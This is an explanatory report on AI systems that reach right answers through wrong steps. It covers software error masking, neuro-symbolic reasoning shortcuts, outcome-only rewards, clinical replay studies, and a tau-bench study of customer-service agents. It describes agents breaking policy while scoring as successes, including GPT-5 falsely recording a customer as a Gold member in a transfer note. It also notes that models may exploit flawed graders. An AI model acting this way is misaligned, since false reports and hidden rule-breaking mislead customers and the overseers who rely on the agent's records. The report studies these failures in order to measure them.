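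They also stopped at the end of the method, before most of the later steps that could hide an error. A smaller experiment by Abou Assi and colleagues supports this explanation. They traced 464 tests in which an error vanished, across nine faulty versions of two programs. In every test, the wrong value was still present when the faulty function finished. When Jahangirova and colleagues ran the whole compiler, they also found masking, although 41 of the 60 cases came from a single defect.

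How often a wrong intermediate result still leads to the right output also depends on the choice of tests. Developers usually fix a defect once an existing test fails, so the defects that last long enough to enter a collection are probably ones that most existing tests miss. This could help explain why 97% of the tests in which Abou Assi and colleagues detected a wrong value still passed. In the whole-compiler experiment, which used JavaScript files from popular projects as inputs, the corresponding figure was about 12%.

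The finding of zero cases within single methods also has limits. The comparison skipped points inside loops, where an error could appear and vanish unnoticed, and the test generator failed on some methods. One of the defects it could not handle later produced eight runs in which an error disappeared inside the method. Jahangirova and colleagues suggest that programming style also contributes, since Java encourages small methods that leave little room for information loss. Studies of C programs had found more masking. For example, *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation* (Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues, 2014) reported it in about 10% of some 7 million test runs with artificial faults.

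The studies suggest that errors usually persist past the component that made them and disappear at a later step. EndoGov fits this pattern because a false subtype is visible on the molecular agent's form and can disappear only when the rules convert it into a tier. However, the software percentages cannot be applied to patients because they depend on each program's faults and tests.

### Masking and correction in language-model agents

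In EndoGov's hard path, a false subtype stays on the form whatever happens to the tier. A system of language-model agents can also notice an error and correct it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inject errors into teams of such agents and compare each agent's inputs and outputs with those from a run without the injected error. An agent may reject the error, revise it or adopt it, and different mixtures of these responses can lead to the same correct answer. For example, a collision occurs when one of three voting agents adopts the error and remains wrong, but the majority answer is the same as if all three had rejected it.

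*Correction* requires evidence against the error. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, focuses on when that evidence becomes available. After a test injects a false result, a later tool call may return reliable data that contradicts it. That data may also arrive too late, after the agent has acted on the false result, or never arrive. Two runs can therefore have the same injected error and the same successful outcome, even though only one agent had the information it needed to correct the error.

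## Can training make a model right for the wrong reasons?

A coincidentally correct run can be a one-off accident, but a model can also learn to misread its input in the same way every time because the misreading gives the right label on all its training cases. Training adjusts a model in response to errors in the labels it outputs, so it doesn't correct a misreading that never causes one. Researchers call such a learned misreading a *reasoning shortcut*.

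Researchers have studied how training can make a model right for the wrong reasons mainly in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with written rules. The network, called the *concept extractor*, turns an input such as a photograph into named concepts. A fixed set of rules, the *prior knowledge*, then derives the label from those concepts. Developers often train the whole system on labels alone, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive. In that case, nothing in training ties a concept to its name, so an output called "pedestrian" can come to represent anything that produces the correct labels.

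### A car that takes pedestrians for red lights

The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. If the network reports a red light whenever it sees either one, the car still stops exactly when it should, so its accuracy is perfect.

More data would not help, because the confused network and a correct one give the same label on every training image, even if the images cover every combination of pedestrians and lights.

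The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network under a different rule. For example, an ambulance on an emergency call may pass a red light but must still stop for people.

| On the road | Confused network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Red light only | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, correctly |
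| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, but should stop |
| Pedestrian and red light | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, but should stop |

The ordinary car also has a problem, although it drives faultlessly. If it stops for a pedestrian on a road with no traffic lights, its log will record a red light as the reason.

### Counting the mappings that fit

Let g be the concepts that are really present and α(g) the concepts that the network reports. β stands for the rules that turn concepts into a label. A mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it gets at least one combination of concepts wrong and yet

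β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed that one can count these mappings before training. The count assumes that each image has exactly one set of concepts and each set has exactly one label. In its simplest form, it also assumes that the network can learn any mapping.

Under the driving rule, only an empty road means "go", so the network must classify an empty road correctly. The other three situations all mean "stop", so the network can classify each of them as any of the three. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that fit the labels perfectly, and 26 of them misclassify at least one situation.

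Some of the 26 are worse for the ambulance than others. In 15, the network labels at least one scene with a pedestrian as only a red light, so the ambulance drives on. Another eight only make it stop at a red light it could have passed. The last three never affect it, because they confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", and it must stop in either case.

Suppose the developers also train the same network on a second task, in which the correct answer is "stop" only if there is a pedestrian. A red light on its own now has a unique pair of labels, so the network must report it correctly. Only the two situations with a pedestrian remain interchangeable, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 mappings. One is correct, and the other three are the ones that never affect the ambulance.

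In general, M combinations of concepts that share a label multiply the number of shortcuts by M to the power M, so the number grows very quickly as rules merge more situations. Gaps in the training data increase it further. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that counts shortcuts automatically for a restricted class of mappings. For a rule that checks whether the number of ones among three bits is odd, the tool found 24 shortcuts when the training data covered every combination and 192 when the data contained a single example.

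The same arithmetic applies to tumour subtypes. EndoGov's RNA matching used patients with known subtypes, so it did not learn them from risk tiers. But if a developer trained a subtype detector on tiers alone, using EndoGov's rules and only stage III patients, NSMP and p53abn tumours would both be labelled "high". All four ways of mapping the two kinds of tumour to the two subtypes would then fit the labels, and three would be wrong. If the developer added patients with low-grade stage IA tumours, where NSMP means "low" and p53abn means "high", only the correct mapping would fit both groups.

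That holds only if the detector processes a tumour the same way at both stages. A network that could infer the stage from its input could learn a separate mapping for each stage and still confuse NSMP with p53abn at stage III. A varied case mix in the training data therefore helps, but how much depends on the information in the detector's input.

### Right labels, wrong concepts

A network won't necessarily learn a shortcut just because the shortcut fits the labels. In their 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues tested how often this happens with three methods that combine networks and rules: DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. One task was to add two handwritten digits after training on every possible pair. They kept training new models until they had 30 per method that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these models had learned a shortcut on the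 addition task, depending on the method, and all of them had on the three-bit task.

When the researchers made each network process its inputs separately, the figure fell to zero for both tasks. A network that processes both digits together can swap them or output another pair with the same sum. Processing each digit separately leaves far fewer ways to get the right sum from the wrong digits.

Separate processing was not enough in a harder version, where training covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 8 as 7 still gets the right sum for 4 + 8. The table gives F1 scores for this task and two driving tasks. F1 combines the share of reported findings that are real with the share of real findings that the system reports, and a perfect score is 100%.

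| Study | Task | Method | F1 for labels | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marconato and colleagues, 2023 | Adding digits | Semantic Loss | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Marconato and colleagues, 2023 | Adding digits | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1% | 0.3% |
| Bortolotti and colleagues | Adding digits | DeepProbLog | 94% | 6% |
| Marconato and colleagues, 2023 | Real driving images | DeepProbLog | 71.4% | 39.4% |
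| Bortolotti and colleagues | Simulated driving | DeepProbLog | 80% | 49% |

Random guessing would score about 10%, so a score of 0.2% means the network consistently reads digits as other digits. An evaluation based only on the sums would rate it nearly perfect.

The driving results are less clear-cut because the labels are often wrong, so some of the concept errors are probably ordinary detection failures rather than shortcuts. But when Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the simulated driving system under the ambulance rule, DeepProbLog's label score fell from 80% to 62%, although the concepts were the same as before.

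### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to annotate the concepts and train on them too. On the real driving images, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 60.5%, while its label score fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. It required annotating 21 concepts per image, and poor annotations limited the gain. Many images lacked annotations for the concepts that justify a left turn, and the network kept merging those concepts.

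Annotating only some of the concepts can barely help. When Marconato and colleagues annotated just the digits 4 and 9 in the addition task, DeepProbLog's concept score stayed at 0.1%. It reached 88% only when they also added a term that pushed the network to use all ten digits about equally often. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires annotations for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

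Training on several tasks can teach a model the right concepts without any concept annotations. On a small set of digit pairs, Semantic Loss had a concept score of 0% when trained only on sums, 76% when trained only on products, and 99.8% when trained on both. This approach requires a second set of labels, and developers must find a second task that separates the right concepts.

The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes a training set of two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. According to the survey, also training on the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct reading of the digits. But order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication, so a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets every answer right. Exposing the swap would take a further example, such as 4 and 2.

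Prototypes need far fewer annotations. The developer labels a few examples of each concept, and the network averages its internal representations of them. It then assigns a new input to the concept with the nearest average. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) labelled one image per digit and raised DeepProbLog's concept score in the addition task from 4% to 96%. In a task with coloured shapes, one image per concept raised the score from 25% to 94%, though ordinary pretraining on augmented copies of the labelled images reached 91%. Leaving one concept in that task without a labelled image cut the score to 65%.

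On real driving images, the gain was much smaller, with the score rising from 8% to 16% using 126 annotated images. The untreated score is far below the 39.4% in the 2023 study, so only the change within each study is informative. Prototypes depend on examples of a concept lying close together in the network's internal representation, as examples of handwritten digits do. EndoGov's RNA matching, which did poorly on its own, also picks the nearest average.

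It may be possible to flag a shortcut even when it can't be removed. A method called bears trains several concept extractors, usually 5 to 10, and encourages them to learn different mappings that all fit the labels. One might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might classify red lights as pedestrians, while both recognise green lights. Averaging their outputs gives high uncertainty about pedestrians and red lights but high confidence about green lights. An ordinary network tends to be confident about all three.

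Training an ensemble takes several times as much computation as training one model and doesn't remove the shortcut, but developers can use it to decide which concepts to annotate first. If extractors fit the labels perfectly but disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the extractors may all have learned the same shortcut.

Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey that a shortcut does no harm if people only need accurate labels under the conditions of training. Concept annotations are worth collecting when the rules or the mix of cases may change, or when people act on the concepts themselves, as doctors do with a tumour's subtype.

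### Rewarding only the final answer

Shortcuts can also arise when the training signal is a reward. The survey describes a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before reaching a door. Because the two objects affect the reward in the same way, the agent can learn to swap their labels. It plays just as well, but the swapped labels will cause errors in a game where only one of the objects counts.

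A similar problem arises in language models under *outcome-based* training, which rewards only correct final answers. The formal definition does not apply directly, because a language model has no fixed set of rules between its concepts and its answer. Its intermediate results are the steps it writes out, and a wrong step can still lead to the right answer. *Process-based* training gives feedback on the steps as well as the answer.

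In an early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained models on school-level maths problems. The outcome-based model learned by reinforcement from final answers, and the process-based model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. They got the final answer wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time respectively. But among solutions with a correct answer, human reviewers found a reasoning error in 19.8% of those from the outcome-based model and 11.4% of those from the process-based model. The best systems in the study also used a separate model to score solutions, which reduced this rate to 3.4%.

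Those models were far weaker than today's, so the percentages are out of date. The mechanism behind them still applies, because much current training uses reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. In a common form, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, 60 with sound reasoning and 40 with flawed reasoning, and 54 of the sound attempts and 12 of the flawed ones reach the right answer. If a right answer earns one point, the average score is 0.66. Each of the 12 lucky attempts scores 0.34 above that, so training reinforces its flawed reasoning. But the flawed attempts average only 0.30, which is 0.36 below the overall average, while the sound ones average 0.24 above it, so on balance training favours sound reasoning.

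If p is the share of attempts with sound reasoning, a the share of those that reach the right answer, and b the share of flawed attempts that do, the average advantages are

sound: (1 − p)(a − b)  flawed: −p(a − b)

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that rewarding answers alone favours correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to produce a correct answer.

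That condition fails for exactly the errors that don't change the final answer. If a flawed method succeeds as often as a sound one, a equals b and the reward does not distinguish between the two methods. The confused driving network is an extreme case, because it and a correct network both give the right answer every time.

A model can also reach a correct answer by memorisation rather than sound reasoning. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Yuan, Mang and colleagues found that models rewarded for correct final answers often jumped to a correct answer that their previous steps did not support. Their tests linked these jumps to memorisation. Such training gives a memorised answer the full reward, whatever reasoning precedes it.

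Training a model with a reward that graded the whole solution against a rubric written for each problem made unsupported jumps 71% less common than under outcome-only training. In a set of competition problems, the share that the model solved correctly and with proper reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This method has drawbacks, since every problem needs a rubric and the grader can make mistakes that the model may learn to exploit.

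## How often do AI systems reach right answers through wrong steps?

The rate depends on whether it is calculated among cases with a wrong step or among cases with a right answer. In EndoGov's external test, 5 of the 20 patients with a wrong subtype (25%) still received the right tier. Those 5 were 6% of the 80 patients who received the right tier.

Software testers usually start from the error and ask how often it disappears. Most studies of language models start from the right answers instead:

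share of right answers with a wrong step = (runs with a right answer and at least one wrong step) / (all runs with a right answer)

A run that reaches the right answer counts if even one step is wrong, so rates tend to be higher for longer runs. The rate also depends on how a wrong step is defined, since it can be anything from an arithmetic error to an unsafe plan to send a patient home.

### Unsafe decisions before a correct diagnosis

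*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 patient cases in stages to AI systems. At each stage, a system saw only the evidence available by that point and its own earlier decisions. It had to give a working diagnosis, recommend tests and treatment, and decide whether the patient should stay in hospital. At the last stage it also gave a final diagnosis.

A Chinese teaching hospital supplied 96 cardiology admissions. Another 96 came from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records, and 108 were teaching cases from ASCENT, a public benchmark that covers several specialties. The researchers tested seven systems on the Chinese cases. They tested only four, all running on their own machines, on the other two sources, partly because MIMIC-IV's terms prohibit sending its records to public AI services.

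Raters with clinical backgrounds scored the potential harm of each decision from 0 to 3, although no real patient received any of this care. A score of 2 meant a credible risk of significant harm, such as delayed treatment, if someone had followed the decision. Chen and colleagues call decisions with a score of 2 or 3 potentially unsafe. The raters also judged separately whether each decision was clinically acceptable, since a test can be unjustified without being dangerous.

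| Source | Correct diagnoses that followed a potentially unsafe decision (95% interval) | Correct diagnoses that followed an unacceptable decision | Average number of decisions before the final one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9–66.9%) | 24.8% | 3.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5–87.5%) | 51.0% | 4.8 |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8–55.3%) | 24.3% | 1.7 |

In the Chinese cases, 78.6% of runs ended in an acceptable diagnosis. Out of every 100 runs, about 43 reached an acceptable diagnosis after a potentially unsafe decision, and about 35 reached one without making such a decision.

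The length of the cases probably explains part of the difference between the sources. When the researchers counted only the first two decisions in each Chinese case, the rate fell from 55.2% to 40.5%, close to the rate for the much shorter ASCENT cases. The choice of systems also affects the rate. The three models that ran on all three sources had a rate of 63.6% in the Chinese cases, so the other systems lowered the average.

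One of the other models, the proprietary frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those correct diagnoses followed a potentially unsafe decision.

The most common failure in the Chinese cases was omitting a time-critical action, which made up 42.0% of failures, compared with 15.0% for settling on a diagnosis too early. The design of the replay helps explain how a system could omit a test and still get the diagnosis right. Test results arrived as they had in the real admission, whatever the system had ordered, so if it forgot a blood test that the real doctors had requested, the result still appeared at a later stage. On a ward that relied on the system, perhaps nobody would have ordered that test, and the diagnosis could have been wrong as well.

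### Who decides what is unsafe?

The clinical raters could not score all 1,289 runs, so an AI judge scored every decision and the raters scored a sample of 300 runs. Three people rated each sampled run, and a senior physician settled wide disagreements. Chen and colleagues weighted the sample to represent all the runs, so the rates in the table are based on human ratings.

The AI judge called 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the human ratings. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.21 on this question and 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable.

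The human raters also disagreed with each other. In a pilot, ten of them rated the same 50 decisions, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was just 0.16 on a similar scale, so a different panel could have produced a noticeably different rate. The raters saw only the evidence available at each stage, but they knew the patient's final diagnosis, which may have made earlier omissions look more obvious than they were.

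Ranking systems by their diagnoses alone can also put them in the wrong order. Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 84.4% of the Chinese cases, compared with 78.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But 91.4% of Gemma's correct diagnoses followed a potentially unsafe decision, compared with 73.0% of DeepSeek's. These figures are based on the AI judge's ratings, which overstate harm.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave five models the complete record from the start instead of releasing it in stages. The share of acceptable final diagnoses barely changed, from 77.4% to 77.8%, but the share of runs with an unacceptable earlier decision rose from 55.3% to 88.7%, again on the AI judge's ratings. Many of those decisions relied on results that did not yet exist at the time of the decision. An evaluation of final diagnoses alone would not have detected the increase in unacceptable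 decisions.

### Correcting the first error

Chen and colleagues also tested whether feedback could put a run back on a safe path. They stopped each of 150 runs at the first decision the AI judge had marked as an error, then continued it several times with different feedback.

| Feedback | Original error gone at the next stage | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
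| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| A correction with the problem, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Telling a system only that its decision was unacceptable worked no better than saying nothing. A correction with clinical content removed most errors, whether researchers wrote it as a structured form or as ordinary prose. But more of those runs later developed a new unsafe problem. Only 39.6% of the corrected runs removed the error, made a defensible next decision and avoided new unsafe problems for two stages.

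Faulty corrections explain little of this, since raters judged that only 9.0% of corrections introduced a risk of their own. Chen and colleagues suggest that systems kept following a correction after new results had made it out of date. In support of this, claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21.0% of the new problems after a full correction, compared with 13.0% after a bare rejection.

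The human raters confirmed only 84 of the 150 original decisions as errors, so some "corrections" changed decisions that may have been fine. The pattern was similar among those 84 confirmed errors, where a full correction removed 54 percentage points more errors than a bare rejection and led to 11 points more new harm.

### Customer-service agents that break the rules

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found a comparable gap outside medicine. The study tested three language models on tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The agent can look up and change records, and must follow a written policy. The benchmark mainly scores the result, such as whether the database ends up in the expected state.

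Cao and colleagues added six checks on how the agent reached its result: whether it obeyed the policy, described the policy accurately, did what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They called a success corrupt if it failed any of these checks.

| Model | Setting | Successes, as a share of all runs | Successes without a violation, as a share of all runs | Share of successes that were corrupt |
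|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

As in the medical study, the ranking changed. Mistral beat Kimi in the shop on ordinary successes but fell behind it once violations counted.

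In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred her to a human colleague and wrote in the transfer note that she was a Gold member. The benchmark counted this as a success because the agent had looked up her record and left the database unchanged. But the colleague could have paid her compensation because of the note. In another run, Kimi put the customer on the right flight but gave the departure time as 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

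Any violation found by the six checks disqualifies a run, whether it is a misquoted baggage allowance or an unauthorised payment. The rates therefore measure how often something went wrong, but not how serious it was.

GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, and Cao and colleagues checked its verdicts in three ways. For forbidden or unnecessary actions, they compared the agent's actions with the benchmark's list of expected actions, which confirmed 215 of 238 verdicts. They checked 150 verdicts on other kinds of error by hand and confirmed 134. They also read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt and confirmed 124. The violations GPT-5 reported were therefore usually real, but reading the runs it had marked as corrupt could not show how many violations it had missed or whether it judged its own runs more leniently.

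Some successes resulted from flaws in the benchmark. In one, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, but the policy did not allow GPT-5 to cancel or change it. GPT-5 refused and offered a new flight for $186. The customer, who was simulated by a program, accepted the offer but ended the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 could make the booking. The database stayed unchanged, and the benchmark counted a success. If GPT-5 had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the benchmark would have counted a failure because its reference label was too narrow.

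### Mathematics and engineering

A mathematical derivation is easier to check than a clinical decision because a reader can test whether each line follows from the ones before. Researchers in mathematical reasoning call a right answer with a flawed derivation a "false positive", which is different from a false-positive trigger. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. The readers could ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer.

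One problem required the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculated the sum as about 3.32 when it is about 3.85, but both round down to 3. In another solution, the model listed seven steps for solving a competition problem, carried out none of the calculations, and gave the correct answer, 245.

Developers often improve accuracy by having a model attempt a problem many times and then choosing one attempt with a scoring model or a weighted vote. Wang and colleagues tried this with up to 256 attempts per problem. Accuracy rose whether they counted all right answers or only those with sound derivations, but the gap between the two measures remained. More attempts produce more lucky answers as well as more sound ones, and a vote on the final answer does not separate them. False positives were more common on harder sets of problems, possibly because the model produced few sound attempts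 to choose from.

The problem was worst for pass@N, a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer. Suppose a model never solves a certain problem properly but reaches the answer by a flawed route 1% of the time. With 256 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%

The measure would then usually record the problem as solved, although the model cannot solve it.

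Unlike Wang and colleagues' study, *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason at length before answering, using 32 questions. It found flawed derivations in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that a small model had answered correctly only through flawed derivations.

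*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues that found far worse results on 455 olympiad problems. Only 12.5% of o1's correct answers and 14.3% of o3-mini's came with fully correct reasoning, and none of the correct answers from three other models did. Those were early reasoning models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

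Correct answers can also contain simple arithmetic errors. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes a program that rechecks each calculation a model writes down. The program flagged an error in up to 23.2% of a model's correct answers, and an expert who ruled on 189 of these flags confirmed 171. This kind of check needs no AI judge, but it can only find errors in calculations the model writes out.

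### Wrong reasons in medical exams

A model can pick the right option on a multiple-choice medical exam while rejecting the others for bad reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on the exam that doctors in Spain take to enter specialty training. For 108 questions, physicians had written comments on at least two of the options. Each model gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting every option, and an AI judge compared these reasons with the physicians' comments.

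Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of correct answers included an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. The models' confidence did not distinguish these answers from the other correct ones. The judge also counted overly vague reasons as failures, and a four-option question gives a model up to three chances to fail. The measure does not cover the models' reasons for choosing the correct option, and those may have been sound.

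The physicians' comments probably made the judge more reliable. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with human experts on 500 medical questions. When the judge had an expert's step-by-step reasoning as a reference, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87. Without that reference, the correlation was 0.01 to 0.27, and the judge gave every model a high score. This matters for studies such as *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, in which AI judges assessed GPT-5.2's explanations for 238 correct exam answers but no clinicians checked the results.

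Human reviewers can also struggle to identify wrong steps behind right answers. Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors*, asked small models to classify intensive-care patients by the breathing support they had received. Two reviewers then searched the correct classifications for hidden errors, including mistakes the model later fixed without saying so. They found errors in all three models but often disagreed about which responses contained them. One common error was to assume that any mention of a ventilator meant a tube in the patient's windpipe, when it could also mean a mask.

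### Did the wrong step matter to the answer?

None of these rates measures how often a wrong step produced the right answer. Kimi's misstated departure time played no part in choosing the flight, so a strict rate of coincidence would exclude errors like it. The miscalculated cube roots were used to reach the answer, but the correct value would have given the same result.

Mang and colleagues come closest to separating these cases. They sorted the flaws in a small model's correct solutions into six types. In 15 instances, the error had no effect on the answer, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks only for the absolute value. In 22, an invalid method happened to give the right number, as when someone "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The largest group was 34 missing checks, such as dividing by x without first ruling out zero. In these instances,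 the model wrote nothing false, and the check would have succeeded.

To find out whether an answer depends on a step, researchers have to change the step and see whether the answer changes. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about medical explanations, where a low score for the written reasoning does not show that the reasoning led to the answer. Chen and colleagues changed wrong decisions, but they followed each run for only two more stages and did not report whether the final diagnosis changed.

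Two of the models that Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested answered 171 exam questions with the same accuracy whether they were given the correct medical image, no image or an image from another question. The correct answers as a group therefore cannot have depended much on reading the image correctly.

The test would be simple with EndoGov, because an engineer could correct the subtype and rerun the rules. Language models are harder to test this way. If researchers correct one written step and let the model continue, the model may also change other steps, so a different answer could have more than one cause.

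## What does the same false trigger do to a low-risk patient?

Suppose a system wrongly reports abnormal p53 in two women with NSMP tumours, both low-grade endometrioid cancers with oestrogen receptors. One woman has stage III disease because the cancer has reached her pelvic lymph nodes. The other has stage IA disease, which has grown only a short way into the muscle of the womb. Guidelines recommend the same treatment for the stage III patient with or without the false finding. The stage IA patient needs no treatment after surgery, but her doctors would now offer her radiotherapy and chemotherapy.

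### Treatment with and without the false finding

The table shows what Concin and colleagues recommend after surgery. It includes a third patient, whose stage IA tumour has not grown into the muscle.

| Patient | Treatment for NSMP | Treatment after a false p53abn finding |
|---|---|---|
| Stage III | Radiotherapy and chemotherapy | Radiotherapy and chemotherapy |
| Stage IA, shallow growth into the muscle | None | Radiotherapy and chemotherapy |
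| Stage IA, no growth into the muscle | None | Generally none, although the tier changes to "uncertain" |

EndoGov's older rules would put the third patient in the high-intermediate tier, where the main recommendation is pelvic radiotherapy.

For the patient with shallow growth into the muscle, the false finding also changes the recorded stage. In the 2023 staging system, a p53abn tumour that is confined to the womb but has entered the muscle is stage IIC, however shallow the growth. Her record would then appear to give two reasons for treatment, an aggressive subtype and a higher stage, but both come from the same mistake. A doctor might doubt the finding because her tumour is low-grade, but real p53abn tumours can be low-grade too. *The emerging role of molecular pathology in directing the systemic treatment* reports that they make up as much as 5% of grade 1 and 2 endometrioid cancers.

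A false result can also affect the operation, because Concin and colleagues encourage laboratories to test the biopsy taken before surgery. Surgeons can consider leaving the ovaries in place if a premenopausal woman under 45 has a stage IA tumour of a low-risk subtype. A false p53abn finding would rule that out. Surgeons normally remove only the first lymph nodes that drain the tumour. If they cannot find those nodes on one side of the pelvis, Concin and colleagues recommend removing all the nodes on that side in high-risk patients, but not in low-risk ones.

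### When treatment does more harm than good

A treatment can prevent recurrences only in patients whose cancer would have come back, but anyone who receives it can suffer side effects. A simple formula compares the two:

net benefit = k·r − h

Here r is the patient's risk of recurrence without the treatment, k is the share of recurrences that the treatment prevents, and h is the average harm per treated patient, on a scale where a recurrence counts as 1. For example, if 30% of treated patients suffer a lasting side effect that they consider a tenth as bad as a recurrence, h is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

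Suppose treatment prevents 30% of recurrences (k = 0.3) and does harm equivalent to 3 recurrences per 100 patients treated (h = 0.03). Among 100 patients with a 40% risk of recurrence, it prevents 12 of 40 recurrences, a net benefit equivalent to preventing 9. Among 100 patients with a 4% risk, it prevents 1.2 of 4 recurrences, a net harm equivalent to causing 1.8. Benefit and harm are equal when the risk r is h/k, which is 10% here.

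If a false p53abn finding makes a patient's risk look like 40% when it is really 4%, her doctor will expect a gain of 9 points from a treatment that on average leaves her 1.8 points worse off. For a stage III patient whose risk is about 40% with either subtype, the same false finding hardly changes the calculation.

These numbers are illustrative. The formula assumes that treatment prevents the same share of recurrences at every level of risk, that it harms every patient equally, and that all recurrences are equally bad. In practice, a frail patient may tolerate chemotherapy worse, and doctors can treat some recurrences successfully. The value of h also depends on personal values, so a woman who fears recurrence above everything else might reasonably choose treatment at a risk of 5%.

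### What PORTEC-3 found

The main trial evidence on adding chemotherapy comes from PORTEC-3, which randomly assigned 660 women with high-risk endometrial cancer to pelvic radiotherapy alone or with chemotherapy. Radiotherapy took 27 sessions, five a week. Women in the chemotherapy group also received two doses of cisplatin during radiotherapy, then four cycles of carboplatin and paclitaxel, three weeks apart.

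Post, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Adjuvant chemoradiotherapy versus radiotherapy alone in women with high-risk endometrial cancer (PORTEC-3)*, report that 74.4% of women given chemoradiotherapy were alive after ten years, compared with 67.3% of those given radiotherapy alone. Severe side effects during treatment affected 45% of the chemoradiotherapy group and 12% of the radiotherapy group. Moderate late effects affected 29% and 19%. Lasting nerve damage affected 6% of the chemoradiotherapy group and none of the radiotherapy group.

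The benefit seemed to depend heavily on subtype. The table compares radiotherapy plus chemotherapy with radiotherapy alone.

| Subtype | Women | Free of recurrence at 10 years | Alive at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| p53abn | 99 | 52.6% v 37.0% | 52.7% v 36.6% |
| POLEmut | 51 | 100% v 96.4% | 100% v 96.4% |
| MMRd | 139 | 72.9% v 76.4% | 68.7% v 74.4% |
| NSMP with oestrogen receptors | 104 | 75.6% v 67.3% | 81.8% v 82.3% |

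The POLEmut results show that treatment can achieve little when the risk is already low. These women qualified for the trial because their tumours looked dangerous, yet only one of the 28 who had radiotherapy alone had a recurrence. Even if chemotherapy prevented every recurrence, about 28 such women would have to receive it to prevent one.

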